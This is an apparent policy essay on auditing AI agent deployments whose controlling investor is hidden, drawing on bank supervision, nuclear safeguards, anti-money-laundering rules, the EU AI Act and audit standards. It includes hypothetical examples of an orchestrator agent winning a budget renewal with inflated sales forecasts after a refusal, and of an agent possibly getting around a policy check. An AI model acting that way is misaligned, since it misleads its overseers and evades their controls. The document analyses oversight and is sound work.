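The tracing procedure works only if the auditor can get records or answers from each party. Suppose the wholesaler's director takes orders from an investor abroad who also directs firms in two other countries and refuses to speak to the auditor. Or suppose the orders come through an account and nobody can say who uses it. In either case, the auditor could examine every local agent and still not know whether the work has a stopping point. Authorities that oversee banks, nuclear programmes and cash payments have faced much the same problem, and all three have widened what they inspect.

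### BCCI and the supervision of whole banking groups

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International, or BCCI, had about a million depositors in 1990, the year before regulators closed it. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banks were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran most of the business from London. *The Regulators*, a chapter of the US Senate's 1992 report on the bank, describes how each authority left supervision of the group to others. Luxembourg did not supervise the whole group because BCCI did no banking business there. The Cayman Islands did not supervise the banks they licensed. The Bank of England considered BCCI a foreign bank and therefore other countries' responsibility, and the US Federal Reserve had no jurisdiction over its small American branches.

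Each authority could see an office or a subsidiary of BCCI, but none had a full view of the bank, even after they knew that it had lost billions of dollars. For years the bank also used two audit firms, one for Luxembourg and one for the Cayman Islands, and neither had the right to examine everything.

Appointing a single auditor did not solve the problem. Price Waterhouse's British partnership audited the whole group from 1987 and kept approving its accounts, including in April 1990, after it had told the Bank of England about evidence of fraud. According to Accountancy Age's *BCCI*, a disciplinary body later fined the firm because its Cayman affiliate's audits for 1987 to 1989 did not properly disclose BCCI's relationship with a separate Cayman group.

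The supervisors did not share what they knew, either. In the spring of 1990 the Bank of England withheld information that the Federal Reserve had asked for, which delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. It also let BCCI move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi, where British and American investigators could not get at them. The Senate chapter mostly credits BCCI's closure in July 1991 to Robert Morgenthau, a local prosecutor in Manhattan whose investigation forced the regulators to act.

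The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) followed a year later and set out what supervisors from the leading economies expected of one another. One home supervisor must oversee the entire group. It must receive figures for the group's worldwide business, satisfy itself that they are reliable, and be able to forbid structures that hinder its supervision. A bank that wants to open abroad needs consent from its home supervisor and from the host country, and the two must agree that each can gather information in the other's territory. If the host is not satisfied, it can keep the bank out, or let it in with restrictions provided the host supervises the local offices itself.

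Britain went further. Lord Justice Bingham, who conducted an inquiry, thought the most important lesson was to outlaw group structures that deny supervisors a clear view. According to Hansard (1992), the record of debates in Parliament, the government responded by promising the Bank of England an explicit power to refuse or withdraw a licence on that ground.

As early as 1992, the law review article *Basle Committee minimum standards* argued that the Basel standards were hard to implement and left gaps through which banks could avoid regulation. By October 1996 the Basel Committee had published 29 further recommendations for removing obstacles to cross-border supervision, according to its *BCBS Compendium of Documents*. The main idea survives in the principles the Basel Committee (2024) now applies, under which a supervisor should limit what a group does and where it does it, and close foreign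 offices if necessary, when something hinders supervision of the whole group.

Practice has improved more slowly than the rules. *Good Supervision Revisited* (2023), a paper from the International Monetary Fund, draws on 60 assessments of banking supervision from 2012 to mid-2023. In nearly two thirds of them, assessors worried about insufficient or poor data, and some supervisors still lacked the power to obtain information about the wider group. An earlier IMF study of 8,590 banks in 26 countries found that banks tended to be less fragile where supervisors had clear powers and independence. The link was considerably weaker for foreign-owned banks, whose local supervisor is only a host. One possible explanation is that host supervisors cannot see enough, but the study did not test this.

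The collapse of the German payments company Wirecard exposed a different weakness. A rule that makes one authority responsible for a whole group does not help if the group falls outside the rule's definition. Enria (2020), writing as head of banking supervision at the European Central Bank, explained that EU supervisors oversee a bank's parent company as part of a group only if banking makes up most of the group's activities. BaFin, the German regulator, decided that Wirecard did not qualify. It supervised Wirecard's bank, but Geier and Sellhorn (2022) explain in *Aufsicht über Finanzholding-Gruppen* that these consolidation rules exempted large parts of the group. According to the law firm CBH, BaFin also considered a district government in Bavaria responsible for money-laundering supervision of the parent. *The Wirecard scandal and the role of Bafin* (2022) reports that in June 2020 Wirecard's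 auditor announced 1.9 billion euros were missing, roughly a quarter of the balance sheet.

### Nuclear inspectors and the undeclared half of a programme

Until the early 1990s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on nuclear material that governments had declared. In Iraq, they accounted for the fuel at declared sites but missed a secret weapons programme, part of which was under way in buildings next to ones they were inspecting (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*). The review mostly blames the safeguards system, not the inspectors' work.

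An IAEA account of the first inspections after the Gulf War mentions years of press speculation about secret activities but no hard information, and national governments held what little information there was. The inspectors discovered these activities only after the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers in Iraq in April 1991. Mayhew (2023) credits those inspections with speeding up reforms meant to show both that a country's declared nuclear material is all there and that it has no undeclared nuclear activities.

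The agency could make some of the changes under its existing agreements. Training material from PNNL, an American laboratory, explains that others needed a new legal instrument. The IAEA's board approved one, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. A country that adopts it gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places, including some that hold no nuclear material, such as factories that make enrichment equipment. The agency also began to evaluate each country as a whole. Analysts compare a government's declarations with inspection results, satellite images and trade data, and look for inconsistencies.

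In 2024, 137 of the 182 countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements had an additional protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could vouch only for the declared material. So 27 years after the protocol was introduced, fewer than half of the 182 countries had received the broader conclusion it was designed to make possible.

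Inspectors can also lose track of what they once monitored. In June, the board of the IAEA (2026) adopted a resolution that refers to Iran's non-compliance over activities at several undeclared locations and notes that the agency could no longer draw a conclusion about material Iran had previously declared. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites* reported that inspectors had been shut out of some key facilities since the war of June 2025. According to Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, the agency's head said later in June 2026 that an interim accord between Iran and the United States gave inspectors access, two days after an Iranian minister had said there were no plans to admit them. The agency can report all this but cannot compel anyone to comply. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes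 that the protocol is voluntary and that enforcement is up to governments.

### Adding up cash and naming the real owner

American rules dating from the 1970s require banks to report cash transactions of more than 10,000 dollars. Clerks who looked at each deposit separately would miss larger totals, so a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and exceed 10,000 dollars in a business day. Three cash deposits of 4,000 dollars at different branches would count as 12,000. Deposits made for someone count toward that person's total even if other people bring in the cash.

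The rule has two limits that will matter for agents. A bank has to add up only what it knows about, and its knowledge is limited to its own customers. The volume of reports is also very large. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies had looked at only about one in twenty of the reports filed over a decade.

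When the customer is a company, you may not be able to tell from its name who controls it. Since 2018 the US Treasury has required banks to ask most new company customers for the names of everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. Other countries have similar rules, based on standards from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets policy on money laundering.

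In a 2022 review, the FATF found that only about half of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, and fewer than one in ten were getting good results. Governments can also weaken disclosure rules after adopting them. The US Congress voted in 2021 to create a national register of company owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting to it.

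### A lead supervisor for a group of agents

Applied to agents, the Basel approach would make one authority responsible for everything a controller directs, in any country. BCCI is a warning against choosing the authority where the controller is registered, because the countries where BCCI was registered had the least to do with its business. For the wholesaler's investor, the sensible choice is the authority in the country from which the investor gives the orders.

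Under the 1992 standards, if the usual division of work between two supervisors does not suit a particular group, either can propose another. If neither acts, the usual division stands. A similar default for agents would mean that a controller still had a supervisor when neither supervisor acted.

The investor's country may have no authority that could do the job, which would be normal at present. The wholesaler's regulator could then treat the local part as if it stood alone and restrict it accordingly, as the Basel standards allow a host regulator to do. It might let the wholesaler use agents only with a fixed budget that a named local person must renew. The regulator would still know nothing about the investor's aim, but it would have limited what the investor could do through this one firm.

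A lead supervisor would also have to start from the person in control, because the investor's firms may have no common parent company. Banking has never fully dealt with this problem. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) describes "parallel-owned banks", which have the same owner but are based in different countries, belong to no common group for supervisory purposes, and escape consolidated supervision. Their supervisors may not know that the banks are connected.

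### Adding up tasks across accounts

The cash rule suggests counting tasks by the person they serve. California's rule on affiliates does something similar with revenue. Suppose a government asked for a report whenever one controller issued more than 100 agent tasks in a day, and the wholesaler divided 150 daily tasks among three agent providers because each was good at a different kind of work. Each provider would see about 50 tasks and report nothing.

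Banks have the same problem, since no bank sees what a customer deposits elsewhere. To fix it, each provider would send its task counts to a central office under an identifier for the controller, and the threshold would apply to the total. This works only if the identifier refers to the same person at every provider, so counting tasks depends on knowing who the controller is.

A daily count would also miss a firm that issues 99 tasks a day for ten years, though a running total would catch it. If the threshold were low, the central office would soon have more reports than anyone could read, as happened with cash reporting. AI could presumably do most of the reading, but someone would still have to investigate what it found.

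### Refusing work from unidentified controllers

In the 1970s a young man with little money applied to take over a New York bank. John Heimann, then the state's chief banking regulator, found that BCCI was behind the application. BCCI had no central regulator or combined accounts, so Heimann could not tell what condition it was in, and he stopped the purchase. He did not need to prove that BCCI had done anything wrong or get help from Luxembourg.

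An agent provider could apply the same principle. Above a certain level of spending, it would ask who decides what the agents do next and whose money pays for them, and it would decline the work if it could not confirm the answers. American banks ask who owns a company's shares and who runs it, and the second question would be more useful here. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department made a similar proposal that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' real owners.

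A provider that asks for the controller's name would also have to check it against something harder to invent, such as payment records. In 1981 the Federal Reserve approved the purchase of a group of American banks after the buyers and their lawyers assured it that BCCI was neither financing nor directing the deal. The assurances were false, and the Federal Reserve had circumstantial evidence at the time that they might be. A provider that accepted any name typed into a form could be deceived in a similar way.

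The government would then have to check the providers, who earn money from every customer they accept. Bingham found that the Bank of England had come to rely on BCCI's auditors "to an excessive extent", as The Independent reported, although a supervisor cannot delegate its duty. A refusal rule also does nothing about controllers who run agents on their own computers, because there is no provider to refuse them. Even so, the rule seems the most practical of the three ideas, since a country can adopt it without anyone else's agreement.

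### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU claims authority over some operators outside its borders. Its AI Act covers any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and any deployer located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if the output of their system is used inside the EU. The Act treats agents as AI systems, so these rules apply to the providers and deployers of agents.

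Suppose a French retailer pays a company in India to rank job applicants. The Indian company runs the software on its own computers and sends back only the ranking. It has never sold an AI system in Europe, but the Act applies to it because the retailer uses the ranking in France. The Act's preamble gives a similar example and says the aim is to stop firms from avoiding the law by sending work abroad. The preamble refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, so a company whose output ends up there by accident may not be covered.

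The Act might well apply to the wholesaler's investor. If the investor lives outside the EU and directs an orchestrator that writes to cafés in Lyon, the letters are probably output used in the EU. The investor would count as a deployer if the agents work under the investor's authority. But the Act would impose few duties here, because the wholesaler's work is not a high-risk use. It also doesn't require anyone to look for the investor. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) advises providers to begin with an inventory of an agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This inventory would help an auditor a good deal, but it need not name whoever issues the tasks.

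Enforcement is weakest against controllers who are hard to find. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must appoint a representative in the EU before selling there, but a foreign deployer does not have to. For most breaches the Act allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But an authority cannot easily collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in Europe, and foreign courts are often unwilling to enforce another state's penalties.

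Data protection law has a similar reach, and its precedent is discouraging. Between 2022 and 2024 the French, Italian, Greek and Dutch authorities fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about 90 million euros in total. Clearview has no office in the EU and denied that EU law applied to it. When the Dutch authority issued the last of these fines, it said the earlier ones did not seem to have changed the company's conduct.

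The rule on output is easier to enforce when there is a customer inside the EU. The authorities can question the French retailer, look at its contract and order it to stop using the ranking, whatever the Indian company does. The cafés in Lyon are less likely to help an investigation, because they only received a letter and may know nothing about who wrote it.

### Where the comparisons fail

Bank supervision works mostly because banks need licences, so a host country can refuse to let a foreign bank open. The wholesaler's investor needs no permission to send a message, and agents can write to cafés in a country where the firm has no office. Agent providers can refuse service, which partly substitutes for licensing, but a customer can change providers much more easily than a bank can get another licence.

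Nuclear inspectors can measure what they are looking for, an advantage that is even harder to reproduce. The IAEA estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60% at 440.9 kilograms before the conflict. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and collected nearly 1,000 samples. If inspectors get back into Iran, they will first check whether the seals are intact and whether anything is missing.

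An auditor cannot put a seal on an instruction. The investor might say "expand the business" once, over dinner, and never contact the firm again, but the director would remember it and the orchestrator would keep working towards it for years. A secret enrichment programme, by contrast, needs buildings, equipment and specialists the whole time it runs, so inspectors get many chances to notice it. For agents, an auditor would have to look for traces of their work, including payment and cloud records. Those traces might show how much the agents are doing without showing who wanted it done.

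The cash rules are the closest match, because they also deal with acts that are frequent, easy and harmless on their own. But their threshold of ten thousand dollars is the same amount at every bank, while an agent task can be anything from a single letter to a month of planning.

Banking supervisors in most countries also share the goal of preventing bank collapses, whereas governments may not agree at all that firms should have bounded aims. A country that hopes to attract AI companies could decide that an investor's plans are not its concern.

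### Privacy and sovereignty

People have good reasons to conceal that they are behind a piece of work. A company may want to keep a planned product secret from competitors, and a journalist may be using agents to investigate a government. A register that linked every task to a person would be valuable to thieves and police states. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened registers of company owners to the general public, holding that it interfered with privacy more than was strictly necessary.

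The court did not object to the registers themselves, so providers could keep the controller's identity private and hand it over only when a threshold or a formal investigation required it. Small users could stay below the threshold and give no more information than they do today. After BCCI, Bingham similarly warned against supervising every bank more intensively when the need was to concentrate on suspect ones. This arrangement answers much of the objection for companies, but less of it for the journalist, who might need a lot of agents and has most to fear from the government that sets the rules.

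Secrecy can itself do harm, as it did to BCCI's customers. From April 1990 the Bank of England relied on confidentiality laws to keep BCCI's condition quiet, and people went on depositing money there for more than a year. Confidentiality later hindered the US Senate's investigation too. Price Waterhouse's American partnership gave the Senate its papers, but the British partnership, which had audited the whole group, refused. It said that British law forbade disclosure and that an American subpoena did not apply to it.

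The sovereignty objection is that one country has no right to inspect a person or firm in another. The Basel standards largely avoid this, because a host country that turns a bank away is only deciding what happens on its own territory. A government that refused agent work from unidentified foreign controllers could make the same argument. The additional protocol also depends on consent, which makes it legitimate but allows some countries to stay outside it.

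That reply is more convincing between equals. If the United States or the EU required firms to name their controllers as a condition of doing business, firms everywhere would have to comply, but a small country that tried it might lose the business. A powerful lead supervisor could also collect foreign firms' plans and pass them to companies in its own country. Supervisors could reduce this danger by sharing the controller's identity, the number of tasks and the total spending, but not prices, customers or strategy. The Basel Committee has supervisors of large international banks meet in "colleges" under confidentiality agreements, which gives host countries a regular way to question the lead supervisor. Governments that distrust each other's AI companies may be unwilling to do even that.

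## What can an auditor certify when part of the whole is out of sight?

Suppose the investor abroad still refuses to speak, and the wholesaler's auditor has to write a report anyway. The auditor has tested the advertising subagent, read the orchestrator's logs and watched the director renew a $100,000 budget at the start of each month. These findings are useful even if nobody knows what the investor wants, but it is hard to word them so that readers don't rely on them for more than they support. Computer scientists and accountants have reached fairly similar answers to this problem.

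### Certificates with conditions

In *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), Abadi and Lamport consider components whose builders don't know where they will be used. No component works properly in a hostile enough setting. A circuit may give a meaningless output if an input voltage is halfway between the levels for 0 and 1. The builder therefore promises only that the component will behave as specified while its surroundings meet stated conditions. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. If the surroundings break those conditions, the promise no longer applies (Abadi and Plotkin, *A Logical View of Composition*, 1993).

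Abadi and Lamport add that the promise must hold at least one step longer than the conditions do. A component that breaks its promise therefore can't use a later fault as an excuse. For example, if the wholesaler's payment tool fails at noon, a subagent that overspent at eleven has still broken its promise.

A certificate of this kind for the advertising subagent might contain three promises.

| What the auditor certifies | Condition | Who has checked the condition |
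|---|---|---|
| The agent spends at most 200 dollars on a task | Every payment goes through the payment tool | The auditor, from the tool's settings and bank records |
| The agent stops within three hours, or sooner if told to | The hosting software enforces the limit and delivers stop requests | The auditor, by testing |
| All the tasks the agent ever receives cost no more than a fixed sum | The tasks come from a source with a fixed total budget | Nobody |

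All three also assume that nobody has changed the agent since the test. The limits on a single task apply no matter who issues it, but the ceiling on total cost depends on where the tasks come from.

To reach a verdict on the whole, someone must show that each component's conditions follow from the other components' guarantees and from what is known about the outside world. Suppose another auditor certifies that the orchestrator never hands out more than 100,000 dollars, provided nobody tops up its budget. That would meet the subagent's condition but add a new one, which fails because the director tops up the budget every month on the investor's orders. Both certificates are accurate, but the new condition depends on a person neither auditor can question.

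An auditor can sometimes certify two components whose guarantees depend on each other. In an example from Abadi and Lamport, two programs repeatedly copy each other's number, and both numbers start at 0. Each program guarantees that its number will stay at 0 if the other's does. Together they do stay at 0, because the first program to change its number would violate its guarantee while the other number was still 0. Each program can also guarantee that its number will eventually become 1 if the other's does. These guarantees are also true, but they don't ensure that either number becomes 1, and in fact both stay at 0.

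The difference is that if a program breaks a promise to stay at 0, it does so at a particular moment, but there is no moment at which it breaks a promise to reach 1 eventually. A spending cap is like the first promise, and a promise to stop eventually is like the second. Suppose the orchestrator will stop once the sales agent reports that no prospects are left, and the sales agent will report this once the orchestrator stops asking for them. An auditor could truthfully certify that each will stop if the other does, yet both could run forever. A deadline avoids this problem, because an agent still running after the deadline has broken its promise. Auditors should therefore prefer to certify caps and deadlines, and be wary of certificates that promise only an eventual stop.

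As of 1995, Abadi and Lamport had applied their theorem on combining such components only to toy examples, and nobody could write the investor's intentions as a formula. The method still helps an auditor lay out a certificate, because it makes an unchecked condition visible.

### Relying on another auditor's work

Accountants who audit a multinational company often depend on other accountants, called component auditors, who audit its subsidiaries. *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (IAASB, 2022) sets the rules for this. One partner at the group auditor's firm remains responsible for the opinion on the whole group. That partner may assign work to component auditors but must make sure that someone directs and reviews it. The group report must not mention the component auditors unless a law requires it to, and it must then state that the mention does not reduce the responsibility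 of the partner or the partner's firm.

Two of the group auditor's checks would also work for agents. The group auditor must evaluate whether the accounts include every entity they should, and must confirm that the figures a component auditor examined are the ones that went into the group's accounts. The wholesaler's auditor would likewise check that no agents are missing from the map and that the subagent the auditor tested is the one the firm runs.

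Group auditors also have to allow for small errors that add up. Suppose errors totalling 100,000 euros would mislead readers of a group's accounts, and each of five subsidiaries has an undetected error of 30,000. Each error is below the limit, but they total 150,000. The IAASB therefore requires the group auditor to work to a lower limit at each component than for the group. The lower limit helps because a group has a known number of subsidiaries when it draws up its accounts. It wouldn't work for the wholesaler, whose controller can always issue another task.

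One audit firm answers for a group's accounts as a whole, but readers can't conclude from its report that every subsidiary's own accounts are correct. The group auditor chooses where to do the work and looks for errors that matter to the group. At the wholesaler, the person who tested the subagent has done a component auditor's job, but nobody has the group partner's job of answering for the whole.

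### Leaving a subcontractor out

Companies that store or process other firms' data often show their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses the company's controls for security and sometimes for related matters such as confidentiality. The accountant uses criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Many of these companies rely on subcontractors, such as a cloud host, and the report can deal with them in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the accountant also tests the subcontractor's relevant controls. Under the carve-out method, the report describes what the subcontractor does but excludes its controls, and lists the controls the company assumes the subcontractor has.

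A reader can rely on an inclusive report for the subcontractor's controls that the accountant tested, but can conclude from a carve-out report only that the company's own controls were sound if the subcontractor's were too. To learn whether the subcontractor's controls were sound, the reader has to get the subcontractor's report or ask the subcontractor.

SOC 2 reports can also list controls that customers must operate themselves, such as closing the accounts of staff who have left. A company that rents out agents could add "issue tasks only from a fixed total budget" to that list. But an ordinary SOC 2 customer has a reason to operate its controls, because its own data are at risk. The wholesaler would have to give up unlimited growth to comply, so a regulator could hardly assume that it was doing so.

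### Qualifying or withholding an opinion

The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* gives auditors two main options when they can't get enough evidence. Ireland uses similar rules, which its audit regulator, IAASA, issued in May as *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026).

If the gap could hide errors that matter but are not "pervasive", the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which states that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the gap. The auditor must also describe the gap. Possible errors are pervasive if they would spread beyond particular items, could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures that are fundamental to understanding them. In that case the auditor must withdraw or issue a disclaimer, which means giving no opinion. A report with a disclaimer states that the auditor "was engaged to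 audit" the accounts, instead of stating that the auditor has audited them.

A reader of a qualified opinion may rely on the accounts apart from the exception. A disclaimer gives the reader no basis for concluding that the accounts are right or wrong. An adverse opinion reports that the accounts are seriously wrong throughout, and the auditor needs evidence to give one.

If the wholesaler had lost the transcripts of three of one day's 150 tasks, a qualified opinion would probably be enough. But the investor's silence calls for a disclaimer, because whether the work will ever stop depends on the investor, so the gap affects the whole question.

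The IAASB also requires an auditor to disclaim an opinion when the auditor has enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but can't form an opinion because the uncertainties might interact. It describes such cases as extremely rare. Interaction is much more common among agents, so an auditor of agents would probably need this rule more often.

### How far to trust the evidence

A reader also needs to know how easily somebody could have misled the auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) proposes a system that grades this on the auditor's independence, the technology the auditor shares with the agent, and the evidence, each from 0 to 3.

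| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What an AI auditor shares with the agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team with the same bosses | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but not the model version | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the firm pays | At most a cloud host | Signed logs that an outside witness can show to be unaltered |
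| 3 | An outsider whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI components, and a separate route to the data | Records that even the provider could not have invented |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Suppose the wholesaler pays an outside firm (2), which reads logs that the provider controls (1) and analyses them with the same model and tools that the subagents use (0). The audit gets a 0. Switching to another vendor's model and tools would raise it to 1, and also having an outside witness protect the logs would raise it to 2.

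Ghanem and Al-Bander use the lowest grade because someone who wants an undeserved clean report can attack the weakest part of the audit. Adding more AI reviewers may not help much. They cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families whose mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. In their mathematical model, an internal team with a second agent from the same family, reading the provider's logs, catches and reports 5.9% of the faults those logs could reveal. The figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible assumptions. No one has measured this rate in a real audit, and the model ignores any testing the human team does.

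The only outside trial so far is by Certisyn, a verification technology company that graded its own published records. It gave itself a 2 for independence and a 2 for evidence, and noted that this was only a self-review. The trial did reveal a weakness in the system, which is that a record covering only the beginning of a file could be signed and protected like any other, and so earn a high evidence grade. Certisyn had checked 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because its tool might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the tool had stopped reading at exactly its size limit.

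Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask auditors to state, for every important record, whether the observation was complete, what it was drawn from, and what they left out and why. A record without this statement can't support a conclusion about anything beyond what the auditor observed. For the wholesaler, this rule matters more than the grades, because an audit of the advertising subagent could score 3 on everything and still contain nothing about the investor. A badly designed audit with a high grade gives only "well-attested irrelevance", because the grades measure how well an audit resists tampering and bias.

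### What the records must contain

Nian and colleagues approach the same problem from the agent's side. They argue that an auditor can defend a verdict after the fact only if the records show what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed the rule and who was responsible. The records must also be protected against later changes. If any of this is missing, the verdict is incomplete or can't be trusted.

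Logs can easily leave out context. In one of their examples, the log shows that an agent looked up customer records and sent an email, but not that a policy check blocked the first draft and a person approved the second. An auditor can't tell from this log whether the agent worked normally or found a way around the rule. Similarly, the wholesaler's records might show a new budget on 1 March, but not that the director had refused it the day before and agreed only after the orchestrator asked again with more optimistic sales forecasts.

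Keeping good records seems to add little delay. Nian and colleagues describe a tool that checks and records each action before it happens, typically adding about 8 milliseconds. But its records only partly show who was responsible, because they identify the agent that acted and the session it acted in, but not everyone further up the delegation chain, where the investor would be.

Reconstructing missing records is much harder. One method hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote what. After researchers removed all the agents' names, the method identified the right agent only 21% to 24% of the time. The alternatives were right at most 4% of the time, but even the higher rate is too low for an auditor to base a verdict on.

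The framework also covers only rules that a machine can check against a log, such as "Every payment must come out of the main budget", and not "Whoever controls the firm will stop at some point". Nian and colleagues have not yet fully audited a working system, their evidence comes from their own tools, and they regard combining several companies' partial records into one verdict as an unsolved problem.

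### Three verdicts on the wholesaler

With the evidence in hand, the wholesaler's auditor could reach three verdicts.

| Verdict | What supports it | What a reader may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| This agent is bounded | Tests of one subagent and its tools | One task will cost at most 200 dollars and last at most three hours | How many tasks will follow, and why |
| This deployment is bounded up to its renewal | A map of the deployment, and proof that every payment comes out of one budget | The deployment will spend at most 100,000 dollars before the next renewal | Whether the renewals will ever end, and whether the investor runs other deployments |
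| No opinion on the controller | A record of what the auditor asked for and didn't get | Nobody has established whether the work has a stopping point | Whether the investor's aim is bounded |

The verdict on the deployment is the most useful to a regulator because it gives a spending limit and the date of the next decision. However, it covers only what is counted in the budget.

Accounting rules would make it awkward to put all three verdicts in one report. Under the IAASB's standard, an auditor who gives no opinion on the accounts as a whole may not give a clean opinion on part of them in the same report, because the two would contradict each other. Applied strictly to the wholesaler, this rule could prevent the auditor from certifying the spending limit to the regulator. That seems too strict, since "at most 100,000 dollars before 1 April" implies nothing about what the investor wants.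 "This agent is bounded" is more likely to mislead when it appears beside a disclaimer, so it belongs in a separate certificate.

### When readers take the agent for the controller

The main danger is that someone reads "this agent is bounded" as a clean verdict on the controller, when the auditor has no opinion on the controller. This can happen without anyone lying. The company that sells the agents might advertise them as "certified bounded", or a bank's loan form might ask whether the firm's AI is certified and allow only a yes or no. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish shortened audit reports and keep the full versions for boards, executives and some regulators. That is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but companies would probably cut the conditions first when shortening a report.

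The mistake is more tempting when there are many certificates. If the auditor certified the subagent on each of the day's 150 tasks, the wholesaler could show 150 clean results. But all of them would depend on the same unchecked condition, so together they would provide no more evidence about the investor than one does.

A better-worded certificate for the subagent would help. It could read: "The advertising agent kept within 200 dollars and three hours per task. We did not examine who issues its tasks or whether they will stop coming. This certificate is not evidence that the firm, or anyone directing it, has a bounded aim." The regulator could require that text wherever the certificate appears, and forbid advertisers from using the word "bounded" without naming what the auditor examined.

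If every certificate carries the same warning, people will soon stop reading it. A certificate's legal effect probably matters more than its wording, and the simplest rule would be that a certificate for one agent never counts as proof that a firm complies. The regulator could also treat any unchecked condition as unmet. Similarly, Ghanem and Al-Bander cap the grade for shared technology at 1 when a company won't disclose which model it uses.

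"No opinion" should also have consequences, or controllers would gain by staying silent. Until someone answers for the investor, the regulator could keep the wholesaler on a fixed, locally renewed budget. Auditing standards distinguish between gaps that a client's management creates and gaps beyond its control, such as those caused by war or another country's laws. The regulator could fine an investor who refuses to answer but not a firm that honestly can't trace an old reseller's account. The temporary limits should apply to both, because a hidden controller would otherwise claim that the account couldn't be traced.

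Some honest firms would lose business this way because they couldn't prove who directs them. Certificates for single agents would also be worth less, and sellers might stop paying for them. But customers would still have a reason to want them, since even a wholesaler that intends to grow forever needs to know that an agent with a 200-dollar limit won't spend 2,000.
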